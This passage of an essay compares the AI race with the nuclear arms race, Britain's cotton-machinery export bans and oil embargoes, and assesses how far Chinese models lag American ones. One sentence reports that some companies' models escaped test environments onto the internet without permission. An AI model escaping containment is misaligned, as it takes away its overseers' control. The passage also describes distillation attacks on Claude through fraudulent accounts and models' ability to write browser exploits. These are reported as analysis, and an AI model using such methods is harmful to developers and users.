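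Two members of Oppenheimer's committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in promising not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the promise would need no inspectors because outsiders could detect a test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, the Soviet programme at this stage depended very little on what the United States did.

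### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). These could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

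| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 100 possible in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,000 in 1961 |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies, majority view | 50–100 launchers |
| August 1961 | Head of Strategic Air Command, according to Daniel Ellsberg | 1,000 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 10–25 launchers |

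Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the government on nuclear war, wrote in his memoir that there were actually four Soviet missiles, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article repeats his statement that the 1961 intelligence estimate gave this figure. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10–25, but Russian accounts published later support the figure of four launch pads at Plesetsk, with a reserve at the Baikonur test range. By either count, the United States was far ahead.

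American estimates of the Soviet missile force fell because photographs from the first spy satellites showed empty ground where analysts had expected missiles. Until then, each military service had tended to make estimates that suited its own interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, correctly thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles, but officials ignored them.

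Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because Congress and the Air Force wouldn't have accepted fewer. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped to produce a real one a decade later. Khrushchev, whose country was now known to be far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and after that crisis the Soviet Union built ICBMs until it had more than the United States.

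Richardson's equations assume that each country knows what the other has. During the missile gap, the United States reacted to its own guess about Soviet missiles, and Khrushchev was trying to make that guess less accurate. Guesswork and deception are both easily possible with AI. The roboticist Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, warns that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and that others might then spend heavily trying to copy something unachievable. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launch pads are large and don't move. Photographs of a data centre don't show how good its models are, although anyone can test models that have been published.

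### Deterrence and the first treaties

By the mid-1960s each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, largely because each kept some missiles in submarines and hardened silos. This mutual deterrence greatly reduced what either could gain by being ahead, but the build-up continued. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at around 40,000 in 1986.

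In 1953, Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks this picture is too optimistic for AI, because rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can learn to cooperate, as the two countries partly did. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The comparison fits if AI can cause a catastrophe that neither side intended, but not if the only danger is that the other side gets ahead, because then refusing to swerve wouldn't cause a crash.

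The first important treaty came in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI early that year, when the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about inspections under a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments of the time couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted about seven visits a year to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept three, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from outside, and left underground testing legal.

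The 1972 treaty on strategic arms froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count them. It didn't limit warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several on each missile. A limit on the hardware for AI training would leave a similar gap, since researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

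### How AI differs from the bomb

Companies such as DuPont built much of the Manhattan Project, but the government paid for it and owned the bombs. When participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) listed differences between AI and the nuclear arms race, they named the leading role of private firms in AI first. Truman could decide on his own to keep the bombs in storage, while companies that need the revenue make most decisions to release AI models.

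Nuclear technology has few uses, and a bomb has only one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even a crude bomb transforms a country's strategic position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. The claim about the bomb holds for a weak country that wants to deter an invasion, but less so for a strong one that wants to coerce others. The United States found that having nine bombs, and then thirteen, gave it little power to dictate to other countries. Still, a country whose AI is a year behind gets most of the benefits of the latest AI, while a country without a bomb gets none of the benefits of having one.

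The arrival of nuclear weapons was obvious. Scientists watched the first test in New Mexico in July 1945, and the world learned of Hiroshima three weeks later. In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days of the explosion. AI, by contrast, progresses through a long series of models, and experts disagree about what each one can do. *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Several companies have admitted that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, but these incidents did little damage that ordinary people could see.

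Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to make one because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium. A thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Espionage should therefore help a follower more in AI than it helped Stalin, unless chips are as hard to obtain as uranium was. Sastry and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, see promise in controlling chips but point out that chips give off no radiation and that published weights have no nuclear equivalent.

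An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count missiles, but they can't see what a software update has changed. Opinions differ on how much this matters. Mauricio Baker compared AI with the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that the problem might be manageable if treaties covered chips and governments developed verification methods in advance.

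AI is useful in peacetime, and this may be the difference from nuclear weapons that affects the race most. A warhead earns nothing in peacetime, and once a country has enough to deter its enemies, another thousand are of little use. Governments could therefore give up tens of thousands of warheads after the Cold War with almost no loss to their citizens. A government that gives up AI also gives up software, medical research and tax revenue. Restraint is therefore a greater loss with AI, but coming second is also much less harmful than in a nuclear war, because the second country still gets some of these benefits.

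Ferguson is less hopeful about peaceful uses. He points out that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and that the bomb came six years before the first nuclear power station. The counts are a poor measure of the balance between military and peaceful use, because one reactor is far bigger and more expensive than one warhead. The order of events is better evidence, but widespread civilian use came first with AI, as hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots while armies were still working out what to do with them.

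### What 43 studies took from the nuclear case

Scholars keep comparing AI with nuclear weapons despite the many differences. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison. She searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

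She sorts the works by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, such as Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret;
- international security and strategy, which includes adapting deterrence to AI;
- international institutions and agreements, above all proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites;
- domestic safety rules, where the model is the regulation of nuclear power stations.

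Her main finding is that most of what authors get from the analogy doesn't depend on AI being like the bomb. They borrow concepts that help describe both the differences and the similarities. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the nuclear security dilemma with economic models of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages a country to deploy an immature system sooner. Authors also learn what to avoid, for example from the Baruch Plan. Because Truman's government seriously proposed handing the bomb to an international body, they can propose something equally radical for AI without sounding absurd.

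The argument about failures is convincing. If inspections worked for plutonium because it is hard to hide, a negotiator who knows this can see what is missing in AI. But Hatz chose works whose authors already thought the nuclear case was worth learning from, so her sample can show how scholars use the analogy but not how often it misleads the people who use it. Her 43 authors also don't support the popular version of the analogy, since they tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, even if military AI might contain one.

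### The dispute in 2026

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, disagrees with them. He made his case to a general audience in June in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). The phrase "most dangerous" comes from the headline and the editors' note, and in his longer paper he calls the nuclear analogy "admittedly imperfect". He sees two races at once. American AI companies compete like the five families in *The Godfather*, with no regulator able to restrain them, while the United States and China compete for world power.

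Ferguson compares the present to 1945–1949, when only America had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson writes that for at least the first six months, America had such a weapon and China didn't. He thinks Beijing might rationally fear an American cyberattack and act before one came. It could demand the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, dare Washington to resist, and so gain control of the chipmaker TSMC.

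Ferguson wants the companies to stop releasing ever stronger models to the public and the two governments to agree on arms control, including a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos. When several AI executives called for a slower pace in September, he distrusted their sudden agreement but took the evidence about what the models could do very seriously (*AIpocalypse Now*, 2026).

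The history of the American nuclear monopoly supports only part of this. Stalin was the weaker party for four years but didn't strike first. He built his own bomb as fast as he could and avoided looking afraid, which suggests that China would respond to an American lead mainly by working harder. China is also much safer than he was, because it already has hundreds of nuclear warheads to deter an attack, however good American hackers become. Ferguson can reply that Xi Jinping faces a less restrained American government than Truman's. That is a fair point about intentions, but Truman was also cautious because his arsenal could achieve so little.

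Ferguson acknowledges that arms control raises a further problem for his argument, because the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up. He argues that China should want talks now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, but the failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence against this. A country that is behind usually suspects that an agreement will keep it there, and it has more to gain from waiting if it expects to catch up in 18 months rather than four years.

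The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that AI, like nuclear weapons, could do enormous harm, for example through crippled computer networks or designed pathogens. The column supports a pact between the US and China but says regulation will probably fail.

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that the world is becoming more dangerous because new technologies are changing warfare, nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of great-power rivalry, and power and advanced technology are spreading to more countries. He says AI connects these dangers because it can help to find targets that survive by moving, such as submarines and missiles on trucks, so his argument doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb. He compares this use of AI to a car insurer's phone app, which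 learns a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving.

Suppose a country hides 200 missiles. If an attacker can find and destroy half of them, 100 remain, which is plenty for retaliation. If the attacker can destroy 95%, ten remain, and at 99%, two remain. The country might respond by building more missiles or by planning to fire them sooner, and either would be a nuclear arms race caused by AI. How close any army is to destroying that large a share is secret, and submarines are still hard to find at sea. Bracken also says that no technological advantage lasts long because rivals copy or counter it, which gives little support to the hope that one country could win and be safe.

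In an article published in late September, Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says three parts of the comparison have received too little scrutiny: who controls the technology, what safety means, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She finds the analogy partly useful on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Many people are uneasy about giving one person so much responsibility in either case.

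A nuclear strike kills people directly and within the hour, whereas a released AI model does its damage later, through malicious users the company may never have heard of. Rules about who may launch a nuclear weapon are therefore a poor guide to AI, where the important decision may be whether to give millions of people access. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international system.

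Gibbons and Ferguson are closer on policy than their titles suggest. She wants to give the American government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and he wants both races to slow down. They differ more over what the nuclear comparison encourages other people to do. Ferguson uses the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s as his model, while the commission that advised Congress used the crash programme of 1942. That programme began as a race against a German bomb and continued after the Americans learned that Germany didn't have one.

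## Cotton textiles and how long a lead in know-how lasts

The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb in four years, with the help of several spies. In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep its cotton-spinning machines, a civilian invention, from every other country. Cotton is in some ways a closer parallel to AI than the bomb is, because private firms owned the machines, sold the product to anyone who would pay, and argued with the government about how much should stay secret.

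### From Indian weavers to Lancashire mills

In the early eighteenth century India was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth. English customers liked it so much that Parliament banned most printed cottons in 1721 to protect wool and silk. British producers working by hand could hardly compete, because wages in Britain were more than four times as high as in India, according to the economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta.

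A hand spinner draws out fibres with her fingers and twists them into one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, let one worker spin several threads at once. The water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, replaced the fingers with pairs of rollers. Each pair turned faster than the one before, which drew the cotton out to an even thickness before a spindle twisted it. A water wheel drove the machine, and children could tend it. In 1779 Samuel Crompton combined features of both machines in his "mule", which made yarn fine enough to rival India's.

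Harold Catling, a historian of the spinning mule, estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. He put the figure at about 2,000 hours for Crompton's mule in 1780, 300 for partly powered mules by about 1795, and 135 for automatic mules by about 1825. The price of one fine grade of yarn fell from 38 shillings a pound in 1786 to less than seven shillings in 1807.

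### What the lead bought

Cotton goods rose from about 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% twenty years later, by Ralph Davis's count. British mills used about 52 million pounds of raw cotton in 1800 and 588 million in 1850. In the early 1880s Britain made roughly four-fifths of the cotton cloth traded between countries. Its share of world output was much lower, since most countries also made cloth for themselves. In 1913 Britain had about 39% of the world's cotton spindles.

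Cotton is the standard example of a leading sector, a fast-growing new industry that is said to bring power to the country that dominates it. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes that cotton explains Britain's rise.

India's share of world manufacturing fell as steeply as Britain's rose. Paul Bairoch put India's share at 24.5% in 1750, 17.6% in 1830 and 2.8% in 1880. These are rough guesses, and a share can fall just because other countries grow. But India also lost most of its cloth exports, and by the early 1880s imports supplied more than half of its home market for cloth.

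Historians disagree about how much machines caused the decline of India's textile industry. Romesh Chunder Dutt and later nationalist writers blamed British rule, which kept Indian tariffs on Lancashire cloth low after Britain had shut out Indian cloth. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson think the decline began before machines mattered, when the break-up of the Mughal empire hurt farming. They argue that this made grain more expensive, so weavers needed higher wages and Indian cloth lost its price advantage. In their view, British machinery became the main cause only from about 1810. Broadberry and Gupta think machines were already shifting the advantage to Britain in the late eighteenth century, but that expensive raw cotton held the shift back until after the Napoleonic Wars. Tirthankar Roy adds that hand spinning collapsed while many Indian handloom weavers survived, partly by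 using cheap machine-made yarn.

India's cotton industry declined partly because it was a few years behind and partly because India was a colony that couldn't set its own tariffs. Nobody who leads in AI has the kind of power over China that Britain had over India.

### The bans

In 1718 Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and artisans who refused to come home could lose their property. From 1750 a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and by the end of the century it had extended the ban to equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. It also forbade anyone to entice coal miners abroad.

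In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied how the bans worked, using the papers of the Board of Trade, the department that coordinated them. He found that the officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

Artisans could lie to get out of England. Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he left without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, "He that imposes an oath makes it", and they laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases like this, as one would expect of a crime that depended on going unnoticed.

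In 1824 Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate but kept the ban on exporting textile machinery. An engineer could now legally go to France and build machines there that he couldn't legally export. The Board of Trade began to license some exports, including tools for making machines, and customs officers had to tell permitted machines from forbidden ones when they arrived disassembled in crates. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

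### Slater, and the machine in France

Samuel Slater, born in Derbyshire in 1768, started work in a cotton mill at ten and later became an apprentice there. According to the economics writer Duncan Weldon in Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*, Slater declared himself a farmer at 21 to get past the emigration ban and sailed for New York. President Andrew Jackson later called him the father of the American factory system, while people in Derbyshire called him "Slater the traitor".

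Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines when Slater arrived, but the local craftsmen who built them had never got them to work properly. Brown had lacked someone with years of experience with machines that worked. Slater had that experience, and he rebuilt Brown's machines largely from memory and had them running by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

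The water frame reached other countries sooner. Weldon dates its arrival to 1779 in France and 1785 in the Netherlands, and says at least 1,000 British artisans went to France between 1710 and 1800. He also reports a consensus among economic historians that the bans delayed the technology's spread by making it more expensive to copy, but couldn't stop it.

Britain's bans plausibly delayed the spread of its cotton machinery, but the French case is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the late 1780s Britain had about 150 mills of Arkwright's type and France had four, even though French manufacturers had known about the machine for a decade. Robert Allen argues that they had little reason to want such machines because French labour was cheap. He calculated that buying a spinning jenny brought an annual return of 38% in Britain and 2.5% in France, and a negative return in India. Jane Humphries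 and Benjamin Schneider dispute his premise that British labour was expensive, because they found that English hand spinners earned very little. If Allen is even partly right, low wages caused some of the delay credited to the bans. His argument doesn't cover America, where wages were high and the obstacle seems to have been a shortage of people like Slater.

### Napoleon's blockade

Napoleon's blockade was a different kind of barrier, and it gives better evidence. From 1806 he tried to close the ports of Europe to British goods. Smugglers kept bringing them in, but by longer routes. Yarn that used to cross the Channel to northern France now went through northern Germany, which made it much more expensive, while southern France was less affected.

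Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared the growth of mechanised spinning across the regions of the French Empire and found that capacity grew more where British goods had become harder to get. It is usually hard to tell whether protection helped an industry, because governments may choose industries that already look promising or have powerful supporters. Here, the amount of extra protection depended on where a region lay and how the smugglers' routes had moved, which allowed Juhász to treat it as a natural experiment.

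Decades after the war, regions that had gained spinning capacity because of the blockade still did more mechanised spinning. Their industry also had higher value added per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not after that. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2014) also found that France and Belgium, both inside the protected area, had larger spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries outside it.

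Britain had banned the export of its textile machines, but French mills already had them when Napoleon's blockade kept out British yarn. The blockade gave the mills a market in which they could learn to use the machines without being undersold by Manchester. A country that loses access to the leader's products can end up stronger if it still has the know-how to make its own. However, France didn't overtake Britain, and French customers paid more for cotton in the meantime.

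Juhász warns against applying the result too directly to the present. According to the American Economic Association (2017), she said that multinational companies now move people and technology far more easily, so a country may catch up much faster, and that the case for protection only really works for countries behind the frontier. That second condition describes China's AI companies fairly well. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and China's own rules keep out most foreign chatbots, so DeepSeek and its domestic competitors have a very large home market without the strongest foreign products. American chip controls hinder these companies by withholding the machinery they need.

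### How AI know-how travels

Much of the know-how behind AI has never been secret. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models are based, and anyone could build one. Companies now say much less about how they train their best models.

When people change employers, they still take know-how with them that published papers leave out. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, went to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He didn't have to hide his occupation, as Slater did when he left Britain posing as a farmer. But a researcher who moves still needs a rich backer, as Slater did, and today the backer also needs chips.

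Know-how also spreads through theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

A competitor can download an open-weight model, study it and train it further without stealing anything, although the weights don't show how the developer made them. The copying goes in both directions. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

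Distillation has no real equivalent in cotton. A French spinner could buy British yarn and study it for as long as he liked without learning how to build a spinning mule. A model's answers reveal much more, because developers can train another model on them. They routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is valuable training material, and also had Claude grade other answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's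 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that it had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. It singled out Zhipu (also called Z.ai), whose GLM series is among the best open-weight models. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* in The Straits Times.

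Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they cover only its own models. It has a commercial interest in the subject and has long supported export controls. Anthropic says that when its defences spoiled the answers Zhipu was getting from a new Claude model, Zhipu switched to an older one and to another company's model. The Board of Trade faced a similar problem when it guarded one port and goods left by another. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that Anthropic expects a permanent contest with those trying to copy its models, and that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

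### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can observe know-how directly, so researchers estimate a lead by giving many models the same tests and finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score.

| What reached whom | Lag |
|---|---|
| Water frame, to France | 10 years |
| Water frame, to the Netherlands | 16 years |
| Water frame, to a working American mill | 21 years |
| General AI ability, closed to open-weight models (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
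| General AI ability, American models to DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | 8 months |
| Cyber ability, closed to open-weight models (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber ability, closed to open-weight models (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. It is the average lag of the best open-weight models behind closed models since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch put the lag at three months. This measure differs slightly from China's lag behind America, although most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

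Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up. But it warned that the result didn't predict whether they would soon repeat the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

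Later tests suggest that they didn't do so quickly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, a stronger Moonshot model released in July. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never took full control, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's newer model, six to seven months behind in cyber ability.

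The longest AI lag in the table comes from CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields. The Decoder suspects that the agency has a political agenda and points out that an independent index by Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's comparison shows a widening one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper that it was 3 to 6 months behind.

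The newest estimates conflict. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said in October that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months, citing pressures that include export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores rise near the top. I put more weight on the results from several fields, which mostly show a lag of four to eight months.

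### Why the gap may be larger than the lag

Developers know which public benchmarks people will look at and can train for them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, including some that aren't public, and found a gap of eight months. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

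Release dates can also mislead. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the true lag is three months longer than the measured lag, unless the Chinese company waited just as long. A lag can be measured only for abilities that the follower has already matched. Nobody can yet say how many months Kimi K3 was behind at taking control of Chrome, because it had never done so at the time of the test.

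Other errors could make the lead look longer than it is. The British institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. China may also have closed models that are better than the ones it publishes.

Even a perfectly measured lag doesn't show how far ahead the leader is today. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. Such scores are uncertain by several points, but the gap since January also averaged 8 points, about as much as OpenAI's models had gained in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes the lag from the current gap. In June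 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60.

### Ten years against eight months

The same lag leaves a larger gap when the leader is improving faster. Between 1780 and 1790 the labour needed to spin a pound of fine yarn on a mule fell by about half, so a manufacturer ten years behind needed twice as many hours. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. The two measures aren't in the same units, but eight months is clearly a larger gap in AI than it was in spinning. If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag will mean a larger gap each year.

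Six months is too short to build an industry, but it is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, or to exploit them. The British institute describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. People with unpatched browsers are exposed to such attacks even if a better model exists in California.

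In cotton, Britain's lead in sales lasted far longer than its lead in know-how. By 1843 it was willing to sell its machines to anyone, yet forty years later it still dominated the world's trade in cloth. Lancashire had experienced workers, specialised suppliers, merchants on every continent and an empire to sell to, and competitors could not acquire these advantages by smuggling. American AI companies may be building similar advantages with their data centres and business customers.

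Manchester also had the advantage of cheap yarn, whereas in AI the followers are usually cheaper than the leaders. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. Some of that difference may not last, because Chinese companies are in a price war and Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030.

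## Oil and what control of an essential input can achieve

Britain banned exports of cotton machines to keep know-how at home. An oil embargo instead restricts the supply of something the target already knows how to use. The United States is now trying something similar with AI chips, and China with the minerals used in magnets and electronics.

A supplier that controls an input has power over a target when the target needs the input for something important, has no good substitute, holds only small stocks and can't buy from anyone else. The supplier usually needs allies to meet the last condition, since few inputs come from a single country. If one condition fails, an embargo can still make the target poorer but probably won't make it change its policy. Even when all four conditions hold, the target may try to seize the input instead of giving in.

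### Three oil shortages

| | Royal Navy, 1917 | Japan, 1941 | United States, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | America supplied about 80% of the Allies' oil | America supplied about 80% of Japan's oil | Arab exporters directly supplied about 5% of American consumption |
| Stocks | Less than three months | 18–24 months | About two months, much of it needed to keep pipelines and refineries running |
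| Other suppliers | Few | None, once Britain and the Dutch joined in | Many |
| Response | Convoys and more tankers | War | Reserves, fuel economy and new oil fields |

Britain chose to depend on oil. It had excellent Welsh coal and almost no oil, but oil gives more heat per ton, needs no stokers, and can be pumped aboard at sea. In 1912 Churchill ordered fast battleships that burned only oil. The following year he told Parliament, "Safety and certainty in oil lie in variety, and in variety alone." In 1914 the government paid £2.2 million for 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP.

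Persia still produced little oil when the war began, so Britain relied on American oil, and German submarines sank tankers carrying it. The Admiralty wanted a reserve of six months' consumption, but by the end of May 1917 it had less than half of that. In July the American ambassador warned Washington that even the main British fleet might run short of fuel. Britain's supply depended more on a friendly supplier and a protected sea route than on owning the oil company.

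In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States, and American officials then refused to release any of it for oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies also cut Japan off. The Japanese navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months in a war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour while the government talked.

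The East Indies produced about 60 million barrels of oil a year, more than Japan needed. Japan set out to take them and attacked Pearl Harbor largely to keep the American fleet from interfering. Japan's refusal to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937, also helped cause the war. But the embargo gave Tokyo a deadline, because Japan had enough oil in stock to start a war but would run short if it waited. Japan captured the oil fields but then lost the tankers it needed to ship the oil home, and its imports fell from about 14.5 million barrels in 1943 to about 5 million in 1944.

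In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The embargo hurt the two targets little more than other countries, because oil companies sent them non-Arab oil and shipped the Arab oil elsewhere. The production cut was far more effective. By December the world outside the communist bloc had lost about 9% of its supply, and the official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel before the war to $11.65 in January.

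The United States kept supporting Israel, although it also pressed for Israeli withdrawals, and most of the Arab producers lifted the embargo in March 1974. The embargo frightened the producers' customers into reducing their dependence on them, but this took about ten years. Over the next few years, the United States created a strategic reserve and set fuel-economy standards for cars, France built dozens of nuclear reactors, and companies developed oil fields in Alaska and the North Sea. Partly as a result, the output of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, nearly halved between 1979 and 1985.

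### Who could cut off whom in AI

The World Bank describes the supply of compute as monopolised at key points by one firm or a handful of them. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google and AMD (United States) | Huawei's best chip is about four years behind |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
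| Most advanced machines for printing circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Can't buy them, and probably won't make its own before 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT has started production, with many defects |
| Electricity | Mostly home-produced | Generates more than twice as much as the United States |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | Dominates both |

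High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

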